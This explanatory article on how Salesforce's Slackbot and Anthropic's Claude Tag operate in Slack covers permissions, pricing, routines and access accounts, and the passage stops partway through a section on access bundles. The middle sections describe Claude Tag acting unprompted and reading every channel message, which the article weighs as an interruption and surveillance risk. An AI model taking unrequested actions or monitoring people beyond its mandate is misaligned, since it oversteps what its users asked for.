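# Claude Tag, Slackbot and Slack Code: how Anthropic's and Salesforce's AI agents share Slack

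## Slack, Salesforce and Anthropic: who makes what

Slack is a workplace chat application where employees message one another, share files and hold calls. Salesforce, an American company, has owned it since 2021. Salesforce's main business is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which firms use to keep records of customers and sales. During 2026, Slack also became a place where people hand work to AI agents. An agent is a product in which a model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, a database or a code repository. A model is a trained AI system that produces text and decisions.

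Salesforce makes Slackbot, and the AI company Anthropic makes Claude Tag. The two agents are easy to mix up because both work inside Slack, draw on workplace conversations to answer questions, and run on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They differ in whom the customer pays, what company data they can reach, and whether they serve one person or a group.

### How Slack is laid out

A company that adopts Slack sets up a workspace, which holds its members, their conversations and the other software they connect. Customers on Slack's Enterprise plans can group several workspaces under one organization, so an administrator can set a policy for the whole company or for a single workspace.

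Most conversation in Slack happens in channels, which are shared rooms for a team, topic or project. A channel is either public within the workspace or private. According to Slack's help pages, any member can find, read and join a public channel, and its messages appear in other members' searches. People can join a private channel only if someone in it adds them, and only its members can find its messages in search. Slack advises customers to use public channels whenever possible. A company that follows this advice makes much of its written record searchable by any employee, and so by any assistant that searches with that employee's rights. Guests, who have access to only one or a few channels, cannot browse public channels, and Slack bars them from using AI apps and agents.

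A thread is a message and its replies, which Slack keeps separate so that a long exchange does not fill the channel. According to Slack's *Use threads to organize discussions*, Slack by default notifies a channel member of new replies in a thread only if that member started the thread, replied in it or was mentioned (with @ and their name). Twenty messages between an engineer and an agent will therefore disturb few people if they are in a thread, but they will also be easy to miss.

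Direct messages are private conversations between two members, and a group direct message can include up to nine people. Users can message an agent one-to-one, much as they would a colleague, or mention it in a channel, where everyone present can read the request and the answer.

In Slack, an app is any additional software that connects to a workspace, from a calendar to a company's own expense tool. Slack counts more than 2,600 apps in its Marketplace. Slack, outside firms and customers' own developers can all build them. By default any member can install an app, though owners and administrators can require their approval for each one first. Whoever installs an app sees the permissions it requests, such as reading messages, posting them or creating channels.

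Most apps also need an account with the company that makes them, and Slack warns that some developers charge for it. Slackbot is included in two of Slack's paid plans, Business+ and Enterprise+, and needs no installation. Claude Tag is for organizations with a Claude Enterprise or Claude Team subscription from Anthropic, so a company that wants both agents needs subscriptions from both Slack and Anthropic.

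### The model, the agent and the place

A model by itself cannot read a channel or file a bug report. It needs an agent built around it, which determines the tools it can use, the data it can see, and what it keeps from one conversation to the next. The same company can supply the model, build the agent, and own the platform where people use it, or different companies can share these roles. The products in Slack combine the roles in several ways.

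Salesforce owns Slack, where people use both Slackbot and Claude Tag. It also makes Slackbot, a personal assistant for one user at a time, which runs on a model from Anthropic. Anthropic makes both Claude Tag, an agent shared by everyone in a channel, and the model behind it. Customers can build their own agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, using Claude or another model, and run them in Slack or elsewhere. Slack Code is a special kind of Slack channel that Salesforce provides for agents from other companies.

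Slack Code creates code channels, temporary channels in which a team and a coding agent work on one project. Despite its name, it is not itself a coding agent like Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for writing and repairing software from a programmer's terminal. Anyone who starts a code channel by hand must choose an agent from a menu before describing the task. *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), the company's launch post, listed Claude, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot and Vercel's agent as ready on the first day, with OpenAI's ChatGPT to follow. Slack (2026) told developers that the agent also opens a channel when a task warrants one, posts updates and closes the session at the end.

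Agentforce is the least visible of the four to an ordinary Slack user. Slackbot is a finished product, while Agentforce is mainly a platform for building agents. Salesforce's *How Agentforce Works* describes an Agent Builder in which an administrator or developer writes in plain language what job the agent has, what instructions it follows, which actions it may take and what its limits are. The actions can be procedures that the company already runs in Salesforce, so a firm with an established process for approving refunds could let an agent trigger it. The finished agent can deal with employees or the firm's own customers through Slack, the CRM software, a website or WhatsApp.

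Salesforce gives the example of a financial adviser who asks an Agentforce agent to summarize client portfolios, flag new industry requirements that affect retirement plans and automatically track clients' consent. The agent combines the firm's client records with current industry rules. A bank would want such an agent to behave the same way for every adviser, which is the reason to build one with fixed instructions rather than have each adviser ask a general assistant. In October 2025 Salesforce relaunched the platform as Agentforce 360. ITPro's *Salesforce just launched a new catch-all platform to build enterprise AI agents* reports that users could now create an agent by describing it in conversation and test it in a live preview. The same release added Slack as the platform's workplace layer, according to eWeek's *Salesforce Agentforce*, a history of the platform's versions.

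The company that makes an agent chooses its model and doesn't have to disclose the choice. When Salesforce (2026) released the new Slackbot in January, its announcement did not mention Claude or Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Salesforce’s AI Assistant Slackbot Gets General Release* (2026) reported a day later that Claude powered the product. By August, Salesforce (2026) had confirmed that Claude runs Slackbot and called Claude the default model for Slack as a whole, a term that leaves Salesforce free to offer others. Anthropic named the exact model behind Claude Tag, its own Opus 4.8, on the day of the launch.

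Slack reviews the apps in its Marketplace and forbids their makers to train language models on customers' data. It also decides where agents appear on the screen and lets each customer's administrators hide them. Slack has let competitors in, so a company can run Slackbot, its own Agentforce agents and Claude Tag in a single workspace. The Next Web's *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* described this choice in the week that Claude Tag appeared.

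The roles also determine where a customer can take a complaint. Slackbot and Claude Tag have the same model supplier. If they answer the same question differently, the cause may well be what each product could search or had kept from earlier conversations, which the product's maker and the customer's administrators decide.

### Tokens and the Model Context Protocol

Suppliers measure the use of a model, and charge for it, in tokens, which are small units of text, often a word or part of a word. An agent that reads a long channel before it answers uses far more tokens than one that reads a single question, so Anthropic lets administrators cap Claude Tag's spending on tokens for the organization and for individual channels.

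The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that the company released it because each new data source had required its own custom connection. A program that offers data or actions is a server, and a program that uses them is a client. Slack has both. Its server lets Claude fetch channels, messages and files for a user working in Anthropic's own application. Slack's *Platform newsletter July 2026* (2026) announced a client for Slackbot, Salesforce's assistant, to which a company can connect any MCP server, including one it wrote itself. Salesforce's *Claudeforce* explains that Salesforce also uses MCP to give Claude access to its customer records and business rules.

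### From the purchase of Slack to Claudeforce

On 1 December 2020, Salesforce (2020) announced that it had agreed to buy Slack in a deal that valued the chat company at about $27.7 billion. Slack's shareholders were to receive $26.79 in cash and 0.0776 of a Salesforce share for each share they held. Salesforce planned to make Slack the new interface to its customer software, where employees would look up a client and act on what they found. That plan had nothing to do with language models, but the agents of 2026 fit into it. Salesforce (2021) completed the purchase on 21 July 2021 and let Slack keep its brand, so some announcements about the chat application come from Slack and others from Salesforce, although the two are one company.

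Salesforce's partnership with Anthropic took its present form on 14 October 2025. Under the agreement that Salesforce (2025) published, Claude became a preferred model in Agentforce for regulated industries such as banking and health care. Claude runs through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, and all of its traffic stays within Salesforce's private portion of the cloud. This containment is central to the agreement, which suggests that customers in those industries had been wary of sending sensitive records to an outside AI company. The companies also planned products for particular industries, beginning with financial services, and a closer link between Claude and Slack. Each already used the other's software. Anthropic reported in its own announcement that Salesforce was giving Claude Code to its engineers worldwide, and that Anthropic's staff used Claude in Slack to summarize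 threads and guide the sales team.

By then, Slack users could already use Claude through an app called Claude in Slack, released earlier that month. The app could analyse documents, search the web and bring in figures from connected business software.

Salesforce released the rebuilt Slackbot on 13 January 2026 and extended it to customers in stages through February. Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta (a public trial before full release) on 23 June to replace the Claude in Slack app. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presented Slack as the first place the product would be available, with others to follow. Rob Seaman, Slack's general manager, praised the launch for "making AI multiplayer", in a statement that Reuters quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026).

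Slack Code followed on 20 August, with Anthropic among its launch partners. On 26 August, Anthropic and Salesforce announced Claudeforce, an expansion of their partnership rather than a new model or agent. Its first product, Salesforce in Claude, is a plugin that lets salespeople consult and update their Salesforce records from within Claude. It went first to a small group of pilot customers, with an open beta planned for September. The plugin reverses the companies' roles in Slack, since Anthropic owns the application and Salesforce brings its data and rules into it.

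## Slackbot, the personal assistant Salesforce builds on Claude

Slackbot is Slack's own example of a personal agent, which serves one user and draws only on information that user may see. Each employee talks to it in private. Two colleagues who ask the same question can get different answers because they belong to different channels and have different permissions in the company's other software.

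For most of Slack's history, Slackbot was much simpler. Slack described it in its help pages as a bot that delivered reminders and told people when a colleague had mentioned them in a channel they had not joined. Teams could also write custom responses, which Slackbot posted whenever someone typed a chosen phrase. Rob Seaman, Slack's general manager, called it a "friendly notifier" in the company's account of the change (Seaman, 2026). It followed rules, so the same trigger always produced the same message, and it could not answer questions nobody had prepared for.

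The new Slackbot has little in common with the old one besides its name. Slack renamed custom responses "automated messages" and told customers that these would now come from the workspace instead of Slackbot. This separates a company's fixed replies from model-written text, which may be wrong.

### How Slackbot answers a request

Suppose an account manager wants a summary of recent meetings with a customer and a canvas (Slack's shared document) for next month's business review. Slack's current help page includes a similar example. The manager opens Slackbot from the sidebar or the top corner of the screen and types or dictates the request.

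Slackbot then searches for relevant material. It can look through Slack messages and files, Salesforce records and the user's calendar. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce releases new AI slackbot based on Anthropic's Claude*, it can also search Google Drive, Box and Atlassian's Confluence, where many companies keep internal documentation. An administrator has to connect the Salesforce records first, and can switch web search on or off. Seaman has used Slackbot to learn how to pronounce new employees' names, according to ITPro's *The AI-enabled Slackbot is now generally available*. Slackbot found the pronunciations in a slide presentation in Seaman's Google Drive.

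Slack says the Slackbot system can reach everything in the workspace, including private channels, but bases each response only on content that the person asking can open. If the sales director discussed the customer in a private channel that the account manager has not joined, the summary will leave that discussion out. The manager will get no sign that anything is missing unless someone mentions the discussion elsewhere. In Salesforce, permissions also apply to individual fields of a record, so a user who can open a customer's record but not see its profit margin cannot get the margin from Slackbot either.

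Slack then sends Claude the question together with the material it has found. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model the relevant documents with each request, so it does not need to have learned them in training. Amazon's cloud service hosts the model. Slack says the model may cache the data briefly but cannot store it in a database or on disk. Slack also rules out training outside models on customers' data. According to Salesforce, the companies that supply the models have no access to that data, so Anthropic does not receive the messages Claude processes.

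Claude writes the answer, and only the user sees it. Slackbot shows each step as it works, such as searching or checking the calendar, and the user can stop it if it starts in the wrong direction. The user must click a button to confirm before Slackbot adds anything to a shared canvas. Past conversations stay in a history tab.

The quality of Slackbot's answers depends heavily on the search, because Claude can't use a document that Slack hasn't passed to it. Seaman told VentureBeat that Slack had worked closely with Anthropic on choosing the right amount of material for each request. Too little leaves out facts the answer needs, and too much raises Salesforce's costs. For the same reason, Slack recommends asking "What decisions were made in" a particular thread, with a link, instead of asking generally how a project is going. Since April, Slackbot has also taken into account whatever the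 user has open in Slack, such as a channel or a customer record, so users have less to explain.

For bigger questions, Slackbot has a deep research mode that searches channels, files, the web, Salesforce and connected tools, then writes a long report. In March, VentureBeat reported that the process took about four minutes. Slack now says complex requests can take up to ten minutes.

### Why Salesforce chose Claude

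Salesforce says it built Slackbot on Claude because of a security standard, FedRAMP, which is the US government's programme for approving cloud software. Slack's commercial service is approved at FedRAMP's Moderate level so that federal agencies can use it, and Slackbot needed a model that met the same standard. FedScoop reports that AI companies generally cannot sell to the government without FedRAMP approval unless they go through a cloud provider that already has it.

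Parker Harris, a Salesforce co-founder and Slack's chief technology officer, reportedly said that only Anthropic could offer such a model when work on the new Slackbot began. The remark comes from 4o4-ai's summary of a January 2026 VentureBeat report, and TechRepublic gave the same reason at the time. Harris also expected to add other suppliers within the year. He called Google's Gemini a strong candidate for its performance and cost, and OpenAI a later possibility.

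Anthropic's own API, through which developers normally reach its models, would not have met the requirement. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says the API has no FedRAMP authorization and directs customers to Amazon or Google instead. So Slack depended on Amazon's approved hosting as well as on Anthropic's model. This fits the arrangement Salesforce (2025) announced three months before Slackbot's release, in which Anthropic became the first model supplier to operate fully inside Salesforce's security boundary.

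Harris's explanation shows why the first version ran on Claude. It is little evidence of whether Claude gave better answers than its rivals, and it would no longer apply once another supplier qualified. Salesforce also had a reason to prefer Anthropic because it has held shares in the company since 2023. Slack's engineers have now spent months fitting its searches and instructions to Claude, and switching to a different model would mean testing that work again.

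Slackbot still runs on Claude. Seaman confirmed this in March, and The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026) reported in May that all the features Slack had announced that spring ran on Claude. The American edition of Slackbot's product page, Salesforce's *Welcome to Slackforce. Build live, interactive interfaces in Slack*, describes the assistant as "powered by Claude" without giving a version. The page also mentions Gemini and ChatGPT as separate agents to which Slackbot can pass a job, so a user may get an answer from Gemini through Slackbot.

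### What Salesforce added during 2026

When Slackbot was released in January, it could search, summarize, draft text and help with a calendar, but could not produce presentations or images. On 31 March, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, presented more than 30 new features at an event in San Francisco (The Next Web, *Salesforce gives Slackbot 30 new AI powers*, 2026). Many did not reach customers until the following months.

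The Next Web described reusable skills as the centre of the update. A skill is a set of written instructions for a repeated task, such as preparing a weekly sales summary, that specifies the inputs, the steps and the form of the result. Teams can write and share skills, and Slackbot applies one automatically when a request matches it. Slack (2026) released skills in April, along with scheduled tasks and the ability for Slackbot to send direct messages, create channels and invite people to them. In May, Slackbot became able to create and change Salesforce records. The user must approve a preview before Slackbot saves anything, administrators decide which kinds of record it may change, and an audit log tracks every action.

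In June, Slack used the Model Context Protocol to connect Slackbot to outside tools, including Google, Atlassian, Box, Notion and DocuSign, and gave it a memory of how each user works (Slack, 2026). Slack's help page now lists Google and PowerPoint presentations among the things Slackbot can create.

Slackbot transcribes meetings through the Slack desktop app, which captures audio from the user's computer, so it can cover calls on Zoom or Google Meet as well as in Slack. According to Salesforce's *Meet the new Slack*, Slackbot delivers a summary with decisions and action items when the meeting ends, and can enter the next steps in the customer's Salesforce record. Slackbot records only if its user asks for notes, and the other people on the call do not make that choice.

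Seaman told VentureBeat that Slackbot could not look at the screen by itself. Users had to take a screenshot and share it. Reports of "desktop monitoring" therefore need correcting, including The Next Web's, which counted "monitoring desktop activity" among the March features. Slackbot did become available outside the Slack window, and since October people have been able to open it in a small floating window while working in another program.

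Salesforce also built simple customer records into Slack for small firms that have not yet bought CRM software. Slackbot reads the channels where employees discuss customers and keeps the contacts, deals and call notes up to date. These records already connect to Salesforce, so a firm that grows can move to the full product without transferring its data. Small companies often start with Slack long before they need Salesforce, so the feature lets Salesforce reach them early.

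In March, Slackbot could turn speech into text and read text aloud, and Slack was still developing spoken conversation. Moore (2026) reported in *You'll soon be able to talk to Slack* on 17 September, during Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, that two-way voice chat was coming. Slack's list of new features for October does not include it, and Slack's help page explains only how to dictate a request.

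The October list does contain a larger change, event-triggered tasks, which Slackbot starts without a prompt when, for example, a deal reaches a new stage in Salesforce or someone posts news of a sale in a channel (Slack, 2026). The user can have Slackbot ask first or let it always go ahead with that task. The second option removes the check that Slack had built into Slackbot's earlier actions.

### Can a team use Slackbot together?

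Slackbot is no longer purely a personal agent if colleagues can call it into a channel and all read its reply, but Salesforce's own pages are inconsistent about whether they can. On its American product page, Salesforce invites customers to tag Slackbot into a channel "so the whole team can build on the answer together". The British version, *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter*, includes the same invitation but marks it "coming soon", and was still online in November 2026. Slack also advertises tagging on its website, but its help page, which covers every step of a conversation, describes only private conversations.

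Most likely, Salesforce has announced the feature but not yet given it to everyone. Customers who want to rely on it should test it in their own workspace, since the advertising doesn't establish whether they have it.

Slackbot already affects shared channels in more limited ways. With a user's approval, it can send messages on their behalf, add people to a channel or archive a channel. Colleagues can also share the instructions they give it. In August, Slack (2026) announced that Slackbot would start "scaling with your team", which mainly meant that a team could share several skills in one package. Each person still runs those skills in a separate conversation, with separate permissions.

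Slack had previously offered an agent for channels called Channel Expert, which answered common questions, such as those about IT or employee benefits, from the contents of its channel and passed harder ones to a human specialist. Slack stopped new customers and channels from adding it on 4 May 2026 and now points them to Slackbot. Tagging would restore some of Channel Expert's functions.

Salesforce promises that an agent in a channel will never bring up data that the employee using it has no right to see, so a tagged Slackbot would still have the permissions of the person who asks. Claude Tag instead uses its own accounts in channels. Salesforce's promise covers only the person asking, however. If a sales manager uses a channel of forty people to ask Slackbot about a contract, any members without access to that contract could still read the answer.

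### Which plans include Slackbot

Every member on the Business+ and Enterprise+ plans can use Slackbot by default, though owners and administrators can restrict it. VentureBeat reported that customers on the Free and Pro plans would get a limited sample from April, but Salesforce's product page still described those trials as something to come in November.

The two plans differ in features and in how many messages a person can send. When Slackbot gained the ability to draft emails and schedule events in Google's and Microsoft's software, only Enterprise+ customers got the feature. In March, VentureBeat reported that neither plan charged extra for use. Salesforce now advertises a fixed price per person for Enterprise+, and Slack's help page refers customers to a separate list of limits and credits.

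Since September, salespeople and service staff have also been able to open Slackbot outside Slack, beside a customer's record in Lightning, the main screen of Salesforce's own software. Slack's Business+ and Enterprise+ plans include this (Slack, 2026), and other customers can pay for it with Flex Credits, Salesforce's prepaid units of use. New customers of Salesforce's Enterprise and Unlimited editions automatically receive a Slack workspace on the Free plan, so most will have to upgrade before their employees can use Slackbot in Slack.

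## Claude Tag, the shared assistant Anthropic puts in the channel

Claude Tag is a shared agent, whereas Slackbot is a personal one. Everyone in a Slack channel uses the same Claude Tag and can read what it is asked and what it answers. An administrator grants it access to company data by channel rather than by person, so a new hire and a department head who tag it in the same channel can reach the same data.

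Cat Wu leads product for Claude Code and for Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks. She calls those tools "very single-player" and Claude Tag "multiplayer" (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, 2026). Each piece of work in Claude Tag belongs to a Slack thread, and the employee who asked for it has no special control over it.

### One task from start to finish

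Anthropic explains the product with an example request in a 19-person channel called #launch-week. At 9:02, an employee named Jordan types @Claude and asks what is still open before a product launch. Claude Tag acknowledges the message within a minute and starts a session, which holds the conversation and the work for that one thread.

The session gets a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in the cloud, where Claude can open documents, run code and draw charts without using Jordan's laptop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users*, sessions run on the same engine as Claude Code, so Claude can return a working file as well as text.

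For Jordan's request, Claude reads 14 open threads, compares them with the launch plan in the company's Drive, lists who each item is waiting on and drafts a summary. It posts these steps as a checklist and ticks them off by editing the message. Slack doesn't notify people about edits, so the channel seems quiet for four minutes while Claude works.

At 9:06 a colleague, Sam, replies in the thread without typing @Claude and asks for last week's vendor quotes to be included. Claude adds them to the work already under way and posts the result at 9:08. Eight items are closed and three are open. The oldest open item is a venue contract that has been with the legal team since the 2nd.

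Sam could also have taken over the task. Anyone in the channel can reply the next day, redirect the work or press a Stop button. When someone stops the work, Claude posts a line naming them. If Jordan and Sam want different things, they have to settle it between themselves.

The sandbox closes a few minutes after Claude finishes. The thread stays in Slack, and a new reply reopens the session in a fresh sandbox. Files that existed only in the old sandbox are lost, but Claude can recreate them on request. Anthropic therefore advises people to ask for drafts along the way during long jobs.

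Finished work survives because Claude puts it outside the sandbox. In another example, from Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, an engineer named Leo asks why a shop's checkout has become slow. Claude compares response times before and after that morning's software release, reproduces the slow database query and begins to open a pull request, which is a proposed code change for engineers to review. Once open, the pull request stays on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, whatever happens to the sandbox.

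The reliable way to change or withdraw an instruction is to write another reply. If Sam edits a reply, Claude receives both versions. If Sam deletes it, Claude gets no notice and keeps the version it has already read, and Anthropic keeps that text in the session's transcript.

Claude can also miss part of a long discussion if someone tags it halfway through. In July, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, Claude received at most the first 50 messages in a thread, so it could miss the most recent ones, which were probably the reason for the tag. Anthropic no longer publishes the number in its guide but still tells users to repeat anything critical.

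Each thread in a channel has its own session and sandbox, so a team can run several jobs at once without mixing them. In some channels, Anthropic now also runs a session for the channel itself. In that session, Claude reads messages outside threads, answers short questions there and opens a thread when a request needs more work. Claude replaces the session after about an hour without activity.

### Four ways a task can begin

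Claude Tag can start working in other ways besides being tagged. These are easy to confuse with each other because in all of them Claude posts a message that nobody has just asked for.

| How the work begins | Example | What sets it off |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tagging | Jordan asks what is still open before the launch | A person's message |
| Scheduled routine | Claude posts the status of open items at 9am every weekday | The clock |
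| Instruction to watch | Claude reports anything in three announcement channels that affects user education | New messages on a topic that a person chose |
| Ambient behaviour | Claude starts to investigate a bug that two engineers have mentioned | The model's own assessment that it can help |

Ambient behaviour is the only case in which nobody asked for the work. Someone set up each routine, perhaps months earlier, though it may still surprise people in the channel.

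Tagging guarantees a response. Once Claude has joined a thread, it reads every later reply there and may answer without another tag.

A Claude Tag routine can run a job on a schedule, watch a channel, or follow a single pull request until engineers accept it. Anyone in a channel can create a routine by describing it, and anyone there can list, change or stop it. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organization but stops if someone removes them from the channel, so a team can keep receiving a report that no current employee requested. Schedules default to Coordinated Universal Time, so a request for "9am" without a time zone may produce a post at the wrong hour.

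A watch needs a topic as well as a list of channels, or it will report too much. In Anthropic's example, Claude checks three announcement channels once a day and posts only when there is relevant news.

Teams can also give Claude a standing role, which it saves to the channel's memory. For example, a team can ask Claude to check each request for duplicates, answer it if the answer exists and otherwise pass it to the right person. By itself, the role only changes what Claude does when someone tags it, so Anthropic suggests adding a weekly routine to catch untagged requests.

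### When an unrequested message helps

Anthropic tells administrators that the current setting, "Respond automatically", is on by default, so a team that adds Claude to a channel should expect unrequested replies unless it turns the setting off. Anthropic's launch post suggested that customers would have to switch such behavior on, saying Claude would volunteer updates and follow up on neglected tasks "if 'ambient' behavior is enabled". But Anthropic's guide from launch week already said Claude might answer a message that didn't mention it.

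On 13 August, Anthropic changed how Claude decides when to act. Until then, a classifier, a small program that sorts messages into categories, assessed each new message on its own to determine whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an example of what this missed. One engineer, Priya, posts a theory about a bug, and another, Devon, posts evidence that bears on it. Neither asks for anything or has time to investigate, and neither message on its own gives Claude a reason to act.

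Claude now reads such messages together, along with the channel's memory and any standing instructions. In this case it opens a thread, starts the investigation and notifies both engineers. It could instead have replied in a sentence, passed the message to a task already in progress or stayed silent.

This case is easy because both engineers want the bug fixed and lose little if the investigation fails. The checkout example is harder. Before Leo tagged Claude, a colleague named Dana had written that checkout felt slow and asked the other people in the channel whether they had noticed. Leo replied that it was slow for him too, which was useful information that Claude could not have supplied.

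Suppose Claude had answered Dana first with a chart of response times. If the figures were right and nobody was working on the problem, the chart would have saved the team some time. If an engineer had already found the cause, 38 people would have received a second, possibly conflicting explanation in the middle of an outage. Claude might not have known about the engineer's finding, because the team could have discussed it on a phone call that Claude had no way to hear.

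Anthropic grades Claude's choices about when to respond by how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it and whether a person would be better placed to answer. These are sensible criteria for Dana's question. The company says Claude has become "roughly 30% better" at these choices, but it doesn't say how often Claude was wrong before, or whether the improvement came from fewer interruptions or fewer missed chances to help.

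The missing figure matters most in busy channels. If a channel had 200 messages a day and Claude wrongly replied to one in 50, it would post four unwanted messages a day. Even if "30% better" meant 30% fewer mistakes, about three would remain, and everyone in the channel would see them. When Claude misses a chance to help, the team is no worse off than it would be without the agent. Silence is therefore the better default in a large channel, and Anthropic writes that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one".

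Claude also stops reading a channel's messages outside threads once about 100 have arrived since it last posted in the channel. Tagging Claude makes it start reading them again.

Members can quiet Claude fairly easily. They can tell it to speak only when tagged, or choose "Only when @-mentioned" on the channel's settings page. A mute command silences Claude in a single thread. According to Anthropic, the thumbs-down button under some replies does the same, so one dissatisfied reader can silence Claude for everyone in that thread. A thumbs-down emoji doesn't mute Claude.

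### When it becomes surveillance

Surveillance is a separate problem from how often Claude speaks, because it concerns what Claude reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* listed "ambient monitoring" among the product's additions. Claude now reads every message in a channel it is following so that it can decide whether to respond. An employee can't tell from its silence whether it has read a conversation.

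Colleagues in a channel could always read one another's messages, but few read everything, and fewer kept track of every unfinished task. An employee might be a week late with a report because of an illness in the family and have told only their manager. If Claude posts a reminder in the channel, the project leader may find it helpful, but the employee gets a public reproach from software that has no information about the illness.

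Ordinary routines may be the greater risk here. One of Anthropic's ready-made examples has Claude post, every weekday morning, anything that "looks like it's waiting on someone". Everyone in that channel at least sees the result. With a watch, a manager can have Claude follow several channels and post its findings in a different one, where the people under discussion may never see them. Managers could already do this by hand with Slack's search, but the effort limited how often they did.

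Administrators have no page or export that shows the individual messages people send to Claude, although an organization's owners can see Claude's scheduled work and memory files. Turning off automatic replies stops the unrequested comments, but Claude can still read the channel's history when someone tags it. Removing Claude from the channel prevents this, though by default it can still search messages by keyword in any public channel, as an employee can.

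Automatic replies make the most sense in channels for bug reports and system alerts, where people want an answer, whoever it comes from, and can check it, and the least sense in channels where colleagues discuss each other's work.

### Direct messages

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude Tag becomes a personal agent. It normally runs on the user's own Claude account, with the tools the user has connected to it, and only the user sees the reply. Every message counts as a request, so the user doesn't need to type @Claude. The organization pays for work in channels, while direct messages usually count against the user's own subscription.

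Wu recommended direct messages for very sensitive material such as personnel data. Colleagues in the channel can't see these messages, but Anthropic still stores a transcript of each session.

Nolan contrasted Claude Tag, a visible member of the team, with Slackbot, a private assistant, and suggested that Anthropic might later offer private assistance too. It had already begun to do so at launch, when users could message Claude Tag directly. The distinction holds in channels, but an employee who messages both products privately is using two personal agents.

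In a group direct message, as in a channel, Claude uses access that an administrator has set up, the organization pays, and people have to tag Claude to be sure of an answer. Employees without a Claude account can try one-to-one messages with Claude for up to seven days at the organization's expense, unless they reach a spending limit sooner.

In July, Claude could use a person's own connected tools only in direct messages. It can now also use them in a channel, for that person's own task and with their permission.

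### What Claude Tag replaced

Under the earlier Claude in Slack app, each employee linked a personal Claude account, and every request began a new session. According to Anthropic's comparison with Claude Tag, the old app had no memory and did no proactive work. A colleague who wanted to continue someone else's task would have had to explain it from the beginning.

Anthropic had also released a preview of Claude Code in Slack in December 2025, which let programmers delegate coding tasks from a conversation. Claude Tag combines coding and general office work under one name. It also runs jobs on a schedule and lets everyone in a channel continue the same session.

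The change moved some setup work to administrators. An employee could start using the old app by linking an account. Claude Tag starts with no access to a company's outside systems, and an owner of the company's Claude organization has to decide which of them it can use in each channel. After that, nobody else has to set anything up, and by default even people without a Claude account can tag it.

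Anthropic still lists the older coding preview for people on its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) in workspaces that have not connected Claude Tag. Those customers can't buy Claude Tag, so the preview remains their way to hand code to Claude from Slack.

### From the June launch to December

Anthropic launched Claude Tag as a beta on 23 June, running on Opus 4.8, and gave administrators 30 days to opt in to the move from the old app. It later set 3 August as the date of the general switch, according to its *What is Claude Tag?*. In channels still set to the old version, people who type @Claude no longer get an answer.

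In early December, Claude Tag was still in public beta, but it was no longer fixed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Release notes* list the release of Opus 5 in July, then Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September. Administrators now choose from the models their organization allows, and can set the choice for all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. They can pick a specific model or a family such as Opus. If they pick a family, the channel moves to the newest version when the organization gets it. People in a thread can also ask Claude to switch models.

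Two channels in the same company may therefore run on different models, and the line under each reply shows which model wrote it. Other models can be involved without being listed there. Anthropic uses Sonnet 5 to review each action Claude is about to take in a channel, and Opus 5 to check tasks that involve a member's personal tools.

Anthropic has also relaxed its rule on channels that companies share with each other. In July, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude never worked in them. Claude is still off by default there, but an administrator can now turn it on with restricted access. People from the other company can then give Claude tasks too, using the tools and instructions the administrator has left attached to that channel.

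## Whose permissions the assistant uses

An agent can open a file only if some account gives it permission. Slackbot uses the permissions of the person asking, while Claude Tag, when working in a channel, uses its own accounts. Claude Tag can therefore open the same files no matter who asks, but the same person may get different answers from it in different channels.

### How Slackbot applies the user's permissions

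Slack extended Slackbot's rule to outside software in June, when it let companies connect their other tools. Slack says Slackbot blocks a request for a restricted database or project if the person asking has no credentials for it.

How well this works depends on how each tool identifies the user. Slack (2026) gave developers four methods. In one, the tool receives the user's Slack ID and determines which features that person can use. Another, "no auth", is for tools that give everyone the same answer, such as a list of public holidays. If a company connected its sales database that way, Slackbot would have no individual permissions to apply, and everyone who could use the connection would see the same figures.

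### Why Anthropic gives Claude its own accounts

Anthropic calls its arrangement "agent identity." Claude's Slack messages appear under the Claude app's name, and its pull requests come from a separate GitHub app. Claude signs in to other tools with service accounts, which are made for software rather than for a person.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), published the day after the launch, gives two reasons why Claude should not simply act as the user. The first is that several people can instruct the same agent, as when three engineers and a product manager debug together. If Claude used an engineer's permissions, it might show the product manager code that the manager isn't allowed to see. If it used the product manager's permissions, it might not be able to read the code at all. Anthropic concludes that no single person's permissions would always be the right ones.

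The second reason is that agents increasingly schedule their own tasks and respond to events after the person who made the request has logged off. Claude therefore needs accounts that belong to the workspace, and an administrator has to decide what those accounts can do.

Anthropic also says a company can cut off Claude's access by revoking one identity instead of checking dozens of employees' accounts. It argues that because Claude holds nobody's personal credentials in a channel, the channel can never become "a side door" into someone's private documents.

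The argument about unattended work is the stronger of the two. A nightly report that a team relies on should keep running after the person who set it up leaves the company, but without using that person's login.

The argument from shared control rules out only using one fixed person's permissions for a whole conversation. Claude could still use the permissions of whoever makes each request. Slack's GitHub app does this, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). When someone runs a GitHub command in a channel, the app uses that person's GitHub sign-in and can access only what they can. Slack's apps for Jira and Asana work the same way.

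Those apps handle one command at a time, but Claude Tag often combines several people's requests. In Anthropic's launch-week example, Jordan asked for a summary of open items and Sam asked it to include last week's vendor quotes. If only Jordan could open the launch plan and only Sam could open the quotes, Claude would need both people's permissions to write one message that the whole channel would read.

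### Access bundles and scopes

An administrator gives Claude access through connectors, each holding one or more credentials for a service such as a data warehouse. An access bundle groups connectors with code repositories, permitted websites and instructions, so the administrator can apply them together.

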